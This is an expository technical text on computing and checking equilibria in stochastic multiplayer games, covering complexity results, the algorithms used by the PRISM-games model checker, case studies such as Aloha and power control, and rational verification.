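In the earlier game, player A can pass the move to player B, who then decides whether A wins alone or both win. To check whether A can win alone in equilibrium, the program deletes the state where B has the move, since B could guarantee itself a win there. A cannot win in the remaining game, so A cannot win alone in equilibrium.

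This takes polynomial time for common objectives such as reaching a goal or avoiding a crash. For more complicated ω-regular objectives, the problem can be NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on how the input describes them. Deterministic strategies with finite memory are always enough.

### Discounted rewards

In games with discounted rewards, a stationary equilibrium always exists, but finding even one equilibrium can be hard. The relevant complexity class is PPAD. Its standard problem involves a huge network of rooms joined by one-way corridors, in which every room has at most one entrance and at most one exit. We start in a room with an exit but no entrance, and have to find another room that has only an entrance or only an exit. There must be one, because the path from the start can't loop and must eventually stop. But the network can have exponentially many rooms, and nobody knows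 a method that always avoids a long search. Fixed points are hard to compute for a similar reason, which is that the proof that one exists doesn't provide a quick way to find it.

In one-shot games with two players, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and deciding whether one exists that gives a player at least a certain payoff is NP-complete. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that finding an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium of a discounted game is also PPAD-complete. In this sense, finding an equilibrium is no harder with many states than in a one-shot game.

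Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria of one-shot games are easy to compute. For discounted games, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved that finding an approximate perfect Markov coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard if the correlation device must use the same distribution at every visit to a state. This holds even for two players who take turns, with a fixed discount factor and a fixed approximation error.

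The difficulty comes from requiring stationary strategies, the same restriction that made the much harder constrained existence problem decidable. If strategies may depend on the time step, we can cut the game off after enough steps and use backward induction. In a turn-based game, each player chooses the best action at every step, which gives an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time. When players move simultaneously, we can compute a coarse correlated equilibrium for each step by solving linear inequalities.

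The approximate constrained existence problem is decidable for discounted games too, because we can turn them into stopping games. At every step, let the game end with probability $1-\gamma$ and pay each player its reward $r_i(s,a)$ for that step. The probability that the game ends at step $t$ is $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so the expected payoff is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

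which is exactly the discounted value. The algorithm of Henzinger and Thejaswini therefore applies.

The exact problem is harder to settle. Brice's doctoral thesis *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2024–25) shows that for discounted games without chance, a program can confirm every "no" answer by searching long enough. A program that also confirmed every "yes" would solve the *target discounted-sum problem*, which asks whether some infinite sequence made up of two given rewards has a discounted sum exactly equal to a given number. Whether any algorithm can solve that problem is a long-standing open question.

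The table lists the main results. Except in the first row and the last two, they concern the constrained existence problem.

| Concept | Games | Strategies | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed value at least a threshold | Turn-based, reaching a target | Any | In NP, and so is the opposite question |
| Nash or subgame-perfect | Turn-based | Any | Undecidable |
| Nash | Turn-based | Finite memory, no fixed limit | Undecidable |
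| Nash | Turn-based | Stationary | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Nash | Turn-based | Stationary and deterministic | NP-complete |
| Nash | No chance moves | Deterministic | NP-complete |
| Approximate Nash | Turn-based | Stationary | FNP^NP to find one; NP-hard to decide |
| Approximate Nash | Stopping | Any | Exponential time; PSPACE-hard |
| Entropic-risk | Turn-based | Any | Undecidable |
| Extreme-risk | Turn-based or stopping | Any | NP-complete |
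| Nash, each player wins with probability 0 or 1 | Turn-based, common objectives | Any | Polynomial time |
| Finding some approximate Markov perfect equilibrium | Discounted | Stationary | PPAD-complete |
| Finding some approximate perfect Markov coarse correlated equilibrium | Discounted | Stationary, with signals | PPAD-hard |

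## How does a model checker compute and check an equilibrium?

No algorithm can decide for every game whether it has an equilibrium with prescribed values, and the algorithm of Henzinger and Thejaswini for approximate equilibria is far too slow to use. PRISM-games can still compute equilibria, in some cases for models with millions of states, because it works backwards from the end of the game, solves a small one-shot game in each state, and keeps one solution of each rather than searching through all the equilibria.

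### A small game in every state

The user first groups the players into coalitions. The members of a coalition share one objective, and the program treats them as a single player whose actions are the combinations of the members' actions, so two members with two actions each become one player with four. For a guaranteed value, there are two coalitions, the one named in the formula and everyone else. For an equilibrium, the grouping assumes that members will pursue the shared objective, because the program never checks whether a member would rather pursue its own goal.

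Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example in which two users share a radio channel. Each has one message and enough energy to transmit once. A user who transmits alone succeeds. If both transmit at the same time, each succeeds with probability $q$. Suppose $q = 1/2$ and the users have two time steps.

With one step left, a user who waits has failed, so both transmit and each succeeds with probability 1/2. The program stores these values and moves back one step. If exactly one user transmits now, the other will have the channel to itself in the last step. If both wait, they will collide in the last step. The game with two steps left is therefore:

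| Success probabilities of users 1 and 2 | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 transmits | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| User 1 waits | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one user transmits and the other waits, so both are certain to succeed. In the third, each user tosses a coin to decide whether to transmit, and each succeeds with probability 3/4. The welfare rule selects one of the first two. If the deadline were later, the program would store the values (1, 1) and go back another step.

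For a model with many states, the model checker solves a small game for every state at every step. Each entry of the small game is the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, as in the earlier proof that games with a fixed number of steps have equilibria. The solutions also give the strategies, since each one specifies how to randomise in that state with that many steps left. The result is exact apart from rounding.

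When one of two coalitions has reached its target or can no longer reach it, the program simplifies the problem by solving an MDP in which both coalitions work for the one whose result is still undecided. This fits the welfare rule, because the finished coalition is indifferent and its help can only raise the total. But the equilibrium value can then depend on help from agents that have completed their own tasks and have no incentive to give it.

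The shortcut fails with three or more coalitions, because a finished coalition could still help one of the others at the expense of another. In that case, the program tracks which coalitions have succeeded and which have failed, and continues to solve games.

### Solving the small games

For a guaranteed value, each small game is zero-sum, and a *linear program* solves it. A linear program maximizes a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and standard software can solve very large ones. In the channel example, suppose that user 2 only wants user 1 to fail. Let $x_1$ be the probability that user 1 transmits with two steps left, and $x_2$ the probability that it waits. The program maximizes $v$ subject to

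$$\tfrac12 x_1 + x_2 \ge v, \qquad x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 \ge v, \qquad x_1 + x_2 = 1, \qquad x_1, x_2 \ge 0.$$

Each action of the opponent gives one inequality. The solution is $x_1 = x_2 = 1/2$ with $v = 3/4$, so user 1 can guarantee itself a success probability of 3/4, compared with 1 in the welfare equilibrium.

To find a Nash equilibrium between two coalitions, PRISM-games uses *labelled polytopes*. Each action of either player is a label. A strategy is labelled with the player's own actions that it never uses and the opponent's actions that are best responses to it. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when together they have every label, because every action is then either unused or a best response. For example, if user 1 transmits and user 2 waits, user 1's strategy has the labels "user 1 waits" (unused) and "user 2 waits" (a best response). User 2's strategy has the other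 two labels.

The program passes these conditions to an SMT solver, which finds values that satisfy both logical and arithmetic constraints. Each time the solver finds an equilibrium, the program adds a condition that excludes that equilibrium's combination of actions and runs the solver again. When the solver finds no more, the program picks the equilibrium with the largest total, breaking ties in favor of the one best for player 1.

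Finding all the equilibria can take a long time. When two players have 16 actions each, there are more than 4.2 billion ways to choose the set of actions each player might use. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report a test game with only 12 actions per player in which finding all 523,251 equilibria took 6,368 seconds. The number of equilibria is especially large when a player is indifferent between several actions, since any mixture of them may then be part of an equilibrium.

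*Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) uses *support enumeration* to extend the method to three or more coalitions. A player's support is the set of actions it uses with positive probability. The program goes through every combination of supports and checks whether each one contains an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, all the actions in a player's support must give it the same payoff, and no other action may give it more.

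In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player who cooperates gets 7, 3 or 0 when two, one or none of the others cooperate. A player who defects gets 9, 5 or 1. Defecting is always better by at least 1, so no support that includes cooperation can satisfy the conditions. This rules out all 27 combinations of supports except the one in which everyone defects.

Most games are harder to solve than this. With three players, the payoff of an action depends on the product of the other two players' probabilities, so the conditions are no longer linear. The program first uses the SMT solver Z3 to discard combinations of supports that cannot contain an equilibrium. It then uses IPOPT, a nonlinear optimizer, to search the rest for the equilibrium with the largest total payoff. Three players with four actions each have $15^3 = 3375$ combinations, and eight players with three actions each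 have more than 5.7 million.

Correlated equilibria need no such search. The unknowns are the probabilities $p(a)$ of the joint actions, and the conditions for obeying the signal are linear in them, so one linear program finds the best equilibrium:

$$\text{maximize } \sum_i \sum_a p(a)\,u_i(a) \quad \text{subject to the obedience inequalities and } \sum_a p(a) = 1,\; p(a) \ge 0.$$

For three players with four actions each, this is a single problem with 64 unknowns, one for each joint action, and 36 obedience inequalities. The number of unknowns still grows exponentially with the number of players.

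To find a fair correlated equilibrium, Kwiatkowska and colleagues minimize the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. They define the highest payoff with logical implications, such as "if player 1's payoff is at least as large as everyone else's, it is the maximum". Because linear solvers cannot handle implications directly, the researchers use Z3, which is much slower at optimization. The implications seem unnecessary, since one could instead introduce two unknowns $M$ and $m$, require $m \le \mathbb{E}(u_i) \le M$ for every player, and minimize $M - m$. At the optimum, $M$ and $m$ equal the highest and lowest payoffs, and the problem is again a linear program.

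### Games without a deadline

If the objective has no deadline, PRISM-games uses *value iteration*, which extends the same backward calculation to more and more steps until the values hardly change. If an equilibrium formula combines an objective that has a deadline with one that doesn't, the program adds a step counter to the states and treats both objectives as having no deadline.

For guaranteed values, the sequence converges to the right answer, but the program has no bound on the remaining error. In the channel example, user 1 can guarantee itself 1/2 with one step, 3/4 with two, 5/6 with three and $1 - 1/(2k)$ with $k$, so the limit is 1. PRISM-games would find this limit without iterating, because it first analyzes the graph of the game to find the states with value 0 or 1.

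Now suppose the channel also loses one message in ten, whatever the users do. The values become $0.9\,(1 - 1/(2k))$, and the program has to iterate. If it stops when the relative change falls below one in a million, it stops after about 700 steps with a value of 0.8994. The true value is 0.9, so the error is more than 600 times the threshold. Kwiatkowska and colleagues acknowledge that their stopping rule gives no error bound. For MDPs and turn-based games, other researchers have developed methods that compute a lower and an upper bound and stop when the two are close.

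Expected costs need another precaution. If a robot can wait at zero cost, a calculation that starts from zero would assign zero cost to waiting forever, although a run that never reaches the target has infinite cost. The program therefore performs value iteration twice. It first replaces every zero step cost with a small positive one, which gives values that are too high, and then iterates from those values with the true costs.

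For equilibria, the program relies on the earlier assumption that play eventually settles every player's outcome. If a player's objective is to keep a condition true until the game reaches a target, the game must reach the target or break the condition with probability 1 under every strategy profile. If the objective is an expected reward until a target, the game must reach the target with probability 1 under every profile. In the 2022 work on correlated equilibria, the assumption must also hold whatever signals the players follow. The program can check the assumption by analyzing the graph.

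The robots on the grid satisfy the assumption because they cannot stand still. If they could wait for each other, both might wait forever, and the assumption would fail. The assumption also excludes models in which two cars can keep yielding to each other, and models that use expected travel time when a robot may break down permanently. For an objective such as "eventually reach the goal", which has no condition that can be violated, the assumption requires every strategy profile to reach the goal with certainty, so the question becomes trivial. "Avoid a crash until reaching the goal" is a more useful objective because a crash also settles the outcome. Kwiatkowska and colleagues had to modify some of their own earlier models to meet the assumption. A designer can instead impose a deadline.

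Without the assumption, value iteration may never converge. In one counterexample, two players take turns, and each can stop the game or pass the move to the other. Whoever stops gets 1/4 and the other gets 3/4, so each wants the other to stop. If neither ever stops, both get 0.

With one step left, the player with the move has to stop. With two steps left, that player passes, because the other will then have to stop. With three steps left, passing no longer helps, because the other player would pass the move back. The player who moves first therefore gets 1/4 when the number of steps is odd and 3/4 when it is even, and the calculation alternates between the two forever. The two players' values always sum to 1, and PRISM-games tests for convergence by checking the sum, so in a game like this the test alone would not detect the alternation.

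### How long the calculations take

The table gives some of the times that Kwiatkowska and colleagues report for welfare equilibria. The covariant games are one-shot games whose payoffs are random numbers with a chosen correlation between the players. The other models are stochastic games.

| Model | Players | Nash (seconds) | Correlated (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariant game, 3 actions each | 3 | 8.7 | 0.08 |
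| Covariant game, 4 actions each | 3 | 598.5 | 0.08 |
| Covariant game, 2 actions each | 8 | more than 1,800 | 0.3 |
| Aloha | 2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Aloha | 4 | 1,042.9 | 58.8 |
| Power control | 2 | 564.5 | 177.9 |
| Public good | 3 | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| Public good | 4 | 71.9 | 35.3 |

Adding one action per player raises the time to compute a Nash equilibrium of the three-player covariant game from 9 seconds to 10 minutes, but doesn't change the time for a correlated equilibrium. Correlated equilibria have a smaller speed advantage in Aloha, the protocol in which users send packets over a shared channel. In the four-user model, a correlated equilibrium is about 18 times faster to compute than a Nash equilibrium, compared with more than 7,000 times faster in the larger three-player covariant game. Players have no choice to make in most states of the Aloha models, so the small games in those states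 are trivial for either method.

Fair correlated equilibria take longer to compute, at least with Z3. Finding one took 2.9 seconds for the three-player covariant game with four actions, and did not finish within half an hour for the eight-player one. For power control with three users, the welfare version took 147 seconds and the fair version did not finish within two hours.

The number of choices in each state affects running time more than the number of states does. In the 2020 experiments of Kwiatkowska and colleagues, PRISM-games found an equilibrium in an Aloha model with 3.3 million states in about 50 minutes. When the players have real choices in almost every state, PRISM-games can compute a guaranteed value within two hours for games with hundreds of thousands of states, but an equilibrium only for games with tens of thousands.

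### What the case studies found

Without a deadline, the two robots on the grid can avoid each other, but a tight deadline makes this impossible. On an $l \times l$ grid with a limit of $l-1$ steps, the diagonal is the only route short enough, so in equilibrium both robots take it. If $l$ is odd, both head for the central cell at the same moment and will probably crash. Their best chance is for an obstacle to push one of them off course, which lets the other through.

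With slightly more time on an odd grid, one robot takes the diagonal and the other takes a longer route. If both took the diagonal, either could improve its chances by going around, even though it might then run out of time, and if both went around, either could do better by switching to the diagonal, so neither case is an equilibrium.

The robots therefore have different probabilities of success, although the situation is symmetric. Exchanging their roles gives another equilibrium with the same total. Since PRISM-games breaks ties in favor of player 1, the robot the engineer happens to list first gets the better role. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also found that the robots need fewer steps on average in equilibrium than they can guarantee when the other robot is hostile.

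The Aloha results show how a deadline can undermine cooperation. Without a deadline, the users in the welfare equilibrium take turns, and a user whose packet fails lets all the others try before it tries again. Sending at the same time as another user makes failure more likely, so no user gains by sending out of turn. The welfare-optimal Nash and correlated equilibria coincide here, so a signal makes the outcome fairer but doesn't increase total welfare.

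When two users have a deadline instead, one still lets the other transmit first. But if that first attempt fails, both transmit at once, since neither has time to wait.

In the power-control study, a phone can raise its signal strength to improve its transmission quality, but this drains its battery and interferes with the other phones. In the welfare equilibrium for two users, one phone raises its power when both batteries are almost empty. If this succeeds, the second phone raises its power in the next step, when the first phone's battery is empty and there is no other phone to interfere with. If it fails, both phones raise their power. The two users get different rewards in this equilibrium. In the fair correlated equilibrium, a coin toss decides which phone goes first, so the users' expected rewards are equal.

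With three users, a signal also increases the total. The signal can determine which phone tries next after a failed attempt, so at most one phone raises its power at a time. Without a signal, each user decides at random, and sometimes several raise their power together. Kwiatkowska and colleagues could compute the Nash equilibrium only for the lowest power limit they tried, because the computations for the larger models did not finish in time.

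In the public-good study, players decide every month whether to invest none, half or all of their capital in a common fund. The fund multiplies the investments by a factor $f$ and divides the result equally among the players. Each player bears the full cost of its own investment but shares the return, so it has an incentive to let others invest. In the three-player model, a shared signal raised both the individual players' expected capital and the total after three months. Choosing the fair correlated equilibrium instead of the welfare one made the players' expected capital equal and reduced the total only slightly.

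In another case study, an investor can guarantee a higher expected profit when players move simultaneously than when they take turns. The investor tries to maximize its profit over three months while a second investor and the market work against it. The market can bar investors, but not in the first month. In the turn-based model, the investor's best strategy is to invest immediately, which guarantees an expected profit of 3.75. When everyone moves simultaneously, the investor can guarantee about 4.33 by investing in the first month with probability 0.49 and otherwise usually waiting until the second month. Kwiatkowska and colleagues obtained this strategy directly from the solutions of the small games.

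### Is the best choice in every state the best overall?

PRISM-games picks the best equilibrium of each small game, but these choices do not always produce the best equilibrium of the whole game. For example, suppose two players play the following game twice and add up their payoffs. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 chooses the column.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
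| D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| E | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the players met only once, (C, C) would not be an equilibrium, because either player could switch to D and get 5. The equilibria are (D, D), (E, E) and a mixture of D and E that gives each player 0.75. The best of them is (E, E).

The program starts with the second round and selects (E, E), which gives each player 3. It then adds 3 to every payoff in the first round. This doesn't change what either player prefers, so the program selects (E, E) again. Each player gets 6, for a total of 12.

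The players can do better by making the second round depend on the first. Suppose they both play C in the first round. In the second round they play E if both played C before, and D otherwise. Each player gets $4 + 3 = 7$. A player who switches to D in the first round gets $5 + 1 = 6$, so neither gains by switching. The threat to play D is credible because (D, D) is an equilibrium of the second round. The profile is therefore subgame-perfect, with a total of 14. No subgame-perfect equilibrium has a higher total, since the first round can contribute at most 8 and the second at most 6.

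For stochastic games, as for one-shot games, Kwiatkowska and colleagues define a social-welfare equilibrium as one with the largest total among all equilibria. By this definition the correct answer is 14, but the procedure returns 12. In their earlier correctness proof for two coalitions, they reason that the computed profile has the best total because the program chooses the best equilibrium in each small game. The example shows that this step is wrong. It also meets the assumption about reaching targets if we add a final state that the game always enters after two rounds.

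The proof that the result is an equilibrium still holds, but the verdict on a formula can be wrong. Asked whether the players have a welfare equilibrium with a total of at least 13, the program answers "no" although the right answer is "yes". When the program correctly computes a total of at least 13, a "yes" is reliable, because the best equilibrium's total is at least as high. For a formula with "at most", a "no" is reliable but a "yes" may be wrong.

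Adding the first round's actions to the state would not help. The program would then solve a separate game for each possible first round, but it would choose (E, E) in all of them and never use (D, D) as a punishment. A shared signal would not help either, because no correlated equilibrium of the single round recommends C.

The fairness rule can fail in the same way. If the three cars from the intersection met on two days, they could take turns and each get a total of 0. Choosing the fairest Nash equilibrium separately each day would instead select the poor randomised one twice. Each car would lose between 18 and 20 points, and the payoffs would be less equal than with turn-taking.

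Choosing state by state still has some merit. After a deviation in the two-round game, both players would prefer (E, E) to the punishment. If they could talk before the second round, they might agree to skip the punishment, and then the threat would not deter anyone in the first round. The program's answer suits agents that will always renegotiate in this way, but it underestimates what agents can achieve when their fixed controllers carry out the punishment regardless.

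### Checking a given profile

It is much easier to check whether a given profile is an equilibrium than to find one. For every player $i$ and state $s$, we need the most that the player could gain by changing its own strategy:

$$g_i(s) = \sup_{\sigma_i} \mathbb{E}^{\sigma^*_{-i},\,\sigma_i}_s(X_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}^{\sigma^*}_s(X_i).$$

The second term is the player's value if everyone follows the profile. Since the profile fixes every choice, calculating this value only requires solving a system of linear equations. The first term is the value of the MDP that player $i$ faces when everyone else's strategy is fixed. Checking a profile in a five-player game therefore requires solving five MDPs, without computing an equilibrium. The largest gain over all players and states is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which the profile is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium, at least if the strategies are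 stationary.

If the strategies have a finite memory, we add its contents to the states. In the two-round game, the memory only has to record whether both players chose C in the first round. Player 1's MDP then has three states. In the second round, its best action is E with a payoff of 3 if both chose C before, and D with a payoff of 1 if not. In the first round it can get

$$\text{C: } 4 + 3 = 7, \qquad \text{D: } 5 + 1 = 6, \qquad \text{E: } 0 + 1 = 1.$$

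The best of these is 7, which is also the value of the profile, so the largest gain is 0. Player 2's MDP is the same by symmetry. If the players dropped the threat and always played E in the second round, a player who chose D in the first round would get $5 + 3 = 8$ in total. The largest gain would then be 1, so the profile would be an ε-equilibrium only for $\varepsilon \ge 1$.

For a correlated profile, the state of a player's MDP must also include the player's recommendation, because the player hears it before deciding. The other players' actions then follow the distribution that the signal implies, given what this player has heard.

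The check is especially useful after value iteration, which does not provide an error bound. Kwiatkowska and colleagues calculated $\varepsilon$ for every equilibrium profile they had computed for objectives without a deadline, and it was always 0. The check can confirm that a profile is an equilibrium, but not that it is the best one. In the two-round game, the profile in which both players always choose D also has a largest gain of 0, but it gives each player only 2.

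## What does an equilibrium value promise, and against whom?

Suppose PRISM-games has computed an equilibrium in which a delivery robot succeeds with probability 0.99, and a separate check has confirmed that no agent gains by deviating alone. The manufacturer can install the robot's equilibrium strategy, but it can't yet promise its customers a 99% success rate, because that rate also depends on the strategies of other agents, which the manufacturer doesn't control. Any promise about the robot has to specify which behavior of the other agents it covers.

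### The stag hunt

In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a large animal together or a small one alone. Kwiatkowska and colleagues analyze a version with three hunters, two of whom form a coalition that acts as a single player. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first and the coalition's second.

| | Neither member cooperates | One member cooperates | Both members cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 does not cooperate | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
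| Player 1 cooperates | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 9 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In the best one everybody cooperates, and the payoffs are (6, 9). In another nobody cooperates, and the payoffs are (2, 4). The third is randomised and also has payoffs (2, 4). In this equilibrium, player 1 cooperates with probability 4/9, and both members of the coalition cooperate with probability 1/3, while otherwise neither does.

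The guaranteed values are also 2 and 4. If player 1 doesn't cooperate, it gets 2 whatever the coalition does. It can't guarantee itself more, because the coalition can hold it to 2 by not cooperating. By the same reasoning, the coalition can guarantee itself 4 and no more.

The best equilibrium triples player 1's payoff, but only if the coalition cooperates. If player 1 cooperates and the coalition doesn't, player 1 gets 0, less than the 2 it could have guaranteed itself. Similarly, if both coalition members cooperate and player 1 doesn't, the coalition gets 0 instead of 4. An equilibrium formula that requires a total payoff of at least 15 is true in this game, even though either side may get 0 by cooperating.

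An engineer can measure this risk with one more calculation. The engineer fixes the controller's strategy, treats all the other agents as a single opponent trying to minimize the controller's value, and solves the resulting MDP. For the strategy "cooperate", this worst-case value is 0.

### Promises about one controller

Let $\sigma_1$ be the controller's strategy, and let $X$ be the quantity that the promise concerns, such as the controller's payoff. A *rational response* to $\sigma_1$ is a choice of strategies for the other agents such that none of them can gain by changing its own strategy alone while $\sigma_1$ stays fixed. If there is only one other agent, a rational response is simply a best response. We write $R(\sigma_1)$ for the set of rational responses. From strongest to weakest, an engineer can promise that $X$ has an expected value of at least $t$:

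- whatever the others do: $\;\forall \sigma_{-1}:\ \mathbb{E}^{\sigma_1,\sigma_{-1}}(X) \ge t$
- against every rational response: $\;\forall \sigma_{-1} \in R(\sigma_1):\ \mathbb{E}^{\sigma_1,\sigma_{-1}}(X) \ge t$
- against some rational response: $\;\exists \sigma_{-1} \in R(\sigma_1):\ \mathbb{E}^{\sigma_1,\sigma_{-1}}(X) \ge t$

A guarantee that holds whatever the other players do also holds against every rational response. A guarantee that holds against every rational response also holds against some rational response, provided that at least one exists.

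Neither implication works in reverse. If player 1 always cooperates in the stag hunt, the coalition's only best response is full cooperation, which gives the coalition 9. Player 1 therefore gets 6 against every rational response, but 0 if the coalition irrationally fails to cooperate.

If player 1 cooperates with probability 4/9, as in the randomised equilibrium, the coalition expects 4 whether both members cooperate or neither does, so both choices are rational. Player 1 expects $34/9 \approx 3.78$ if both cooperate and $10/9 \approx 1.11$ if neither does. It can therefore expect 3.78 against *some* rational response, but only 1.11 against *every* rational response. The 1.11 is less than both the 2 it gets in the equilibrium and its guaranteed value.

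### Claims about the whole system

A verifier can also prove, without fixing a controller, that a property holds in every equilibrium of the system or in some equilibrium. The first claim implies the second if the system has an equilibrium. If a property holds in an equilibrium $\sigma^*$, a controller that plays $\sigma_1^*$ satisfies it against at least one rational response. The other agents' strategies in $\sigma^*$ are such a response, since none of these agents can gain by deviating alone.

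In every equilibrium, each player gets at least the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Guarantees about other properties may not hold in equilibrium. For example, a robot may be able to avoid scratching the floor whatever the others do, but if scratches don't lower its payoff, it may still scratch the floor in equilibrium.

A guarantee that holds against every rational response doesn't carry over in the same way. Suppose a delivery company can program its robots to drive carefully or fast, and a shop decides whether to order from the company.

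| Payoffs to the company and the shop | Shop orders | Shop doesn't order |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Fast | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Driving fast is better for the company whatever the shop does, so in the only equilibrium the robots drive fast, the shop doesn't order, and both get 0. If the company commits to careful driving, the shop's best response is to order, which guarantees the company 3 against any rational response. The results differ because the Nash condition holds the shop's choice fixed, so a company that switches to careful driving in equilibrium still gets no orders and receives −1.

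### Committing first

In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other players, the followers, respond to it. The *Stackelberg value* is the supremum of the payoffs that the leader can guarantee itself against every rational response.

The delivery company can do even better than 3 by randomising. If its robots drive carefully with probability $p$, the shop expects $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ from ordering, so it orders whenever $p > 1/2$. The company then expects

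$$3p + 4(1-p) = 4 - p.$$

The company gets almost 3.5 by choosing $p$ just above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the shop is indifferent and may not order, and then the company gets −0.5. The Stackelberg value is therefore 3.5, but no strategy guarantees it. Many economists assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, so the value they calculate holds against *some* rational response, but not necessarily every one.

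| Highest payoff one can promise | Player 1 in the stag hunt | Delivery company |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the others do | 2 | 0 |
| Against every rational response | 6 | just under 3.5 |
| Against some rational response | 6 | 3.5 |
| In every equilibrium | 2 | 0 |
| In some equilibrium | 6 | 0 |

The Stackelberg value is never below the guaranteed value, but it can be below the value of the best equilibrium. Suppose a robot is stuck and can do nothing, and a passing robot neither gains nor loses by helping it. The passing robot helps in one equilibrium and drives on in another, and the stuck robot cannot influence which one occurs.

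A commitment works only if the followers know the leader's strategy and believe the leader will stick to it. Once the shop has ordered, the company would gain by making its robots drive fast, so the shop needs some assurance that the company can't reprogram them. A randomised commitment is even harder to verify, since a single careful delivery doesn't show whether $p$ is 0.51 or 0.3.

### Rational verification

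*Rational verification* checks whether a property holds in equilibrium or against rational responses. Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Rational Verification*, present it as a step from model checking to equilibrium checking. In the standard version, each agent in a model has a goal, and the problem is to decide whether a property holds in some equilibrium (*E-Nash*) or in every equilibrium (*A-Nash*). Researchers usually write the goals and the property in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which can express conditions on a run such as "every request eventually gets an answer".

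Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, argue that ordinary model checking of such systems may find a run that violates a property, but that the run is irrelevant if it would require an agent to act against its own goal. Their tool EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment, checks whether a system has a Nash equilibrium and whether a property holds in some or every equilibrium. It can also construct the agents' strategies. To decide whether a property holds in every equilibrium, a program can search for an equilibrium that violates it.

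EVE can check whether a property holds in every equilibrium, whereas the equilibrium formulas in PRISM-games concern a single equilibrium chosen for its total payoff or fairness. However, EVE's models contain no chance and its agents don't randomise, while PRISM-games allows chance and can also check worst-case guarantees written in rPATL.

*Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues, 2021) extended both problems to games with chance, simultaneous moves and randomised strategies. In one example, a sender and a receiver try to transfer $n$ blocks of data. In each step, each can communicate or stay idle. A block gets through only if both communicate, and even then the network loses it with probability $p$. After any failure, they restart from the first block. Each agent's goal is that the transfer eventually succeeds with probability 1.

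If both agents communicate with positive probability in every state, they will eventually get $n$ successes in a row, so both reach their goals and neither can gain by deviating. If both always stay idle, nothing gets through, but neither can change this alone. Both cases are equilibria, so the transfer succeeds in some equilibria but not all.

The same paper describes a network of servers in which every message eventually gets through in every equilibrium. This is because each server can secure its own goal by resending a message until the receiver has taken it from its inbox.

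In these games an agent's payoff depends only on whether its goal holds with probability 1. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0 give the same payoff, and the time to success doesn't matter. Suppose the data has ten blocks and the network loses one block in ten. If both agents always communicate, the transfer takes about 19 steps on average. If each tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to communicate, it takes about 3.9 million. Both profiles are equilibria in which the transfer succeeds with probability 1.

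This simplification makes the problems decidable. The algorithm tries every possible set of winners, the agents whose goals hold with probability 1. For each set, it adapts the earlier algorithm for games in which each player wins with probability 0 or 1. It now only has to rule out deviations that let a loser reach its goal with probability 1, and the single controller must satisfy the property as well as the winners' goals. Both E-Nash and A-Nash are 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the input size. This complexity comes largely from LTL, because checking an LTL property of a single agent's MDP is already 2EXPTIME-complete.

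The problem is easier for simpler goals, such as reaching a target or avoiding a crash with probability 1. *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) proves that the two-player games behind rational verification are then PSPACE-complete, which settles a question that earlier work had left open.

If agents instead maximize the *probability* of reaching their goals, E-Nash becomes undecidable. *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals* (Hyland, Gutierrez et al., 2024) proves this for turn-based games with only three players and deterministic strategies. Ummels and Wojtczak's earlier proof for deterministic strategies needed nine players, though their players had simpler goals. Limiting the agents' memory in advance makes the problem PSPACE-complete.

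Even when finding a suitable equilibrium is undecidable, a program can still check a proposed profile. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) shows that, in finite-horizon games with chance, checking a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE, whereas checking a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete. Subgame perfection, the stricter concept, therefore appears easier to check.

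A subgame-perfect equilibrium must hold after every history, so a program can test each decision separately by checking whether an agent would gain by changing one action and then returning to its strategy. A Nash equilibrium may prescribe poor actions after histories that never arise in play. To find out whether a deviation would benefit an agent, the program therefore has to work out that agent's best play backwards from the deadline, and it can't split that calculation into independent tests.

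### Verifying a fixed controller

E-Nash and A-Nash treat all agents alike, but a manufacturer usually wants to verify one particular controller. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) addresses this case by checking whether every rational response to a given controller satisfies a property. The games it covers have no chance events or randomised strategies.

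To solve this problem, they build the controller into the game. Each state of the new game records the system's state and the controller's memory. Wherever the controller would choose an action, the new game allows only the one it prescribes. The equilibria of the new game correspond exactly to the rational responses, so it is enough to check whether every equilibrium has the property.

A specification may also leave some choices to the programmers who implement it. A fictional player called Demon makes these choices. Demon always receives a payoff of 0, so it is indifferent between its options, and any of its choices can be part of an equilibrium. The check therefore covers every controller that the specification allows.

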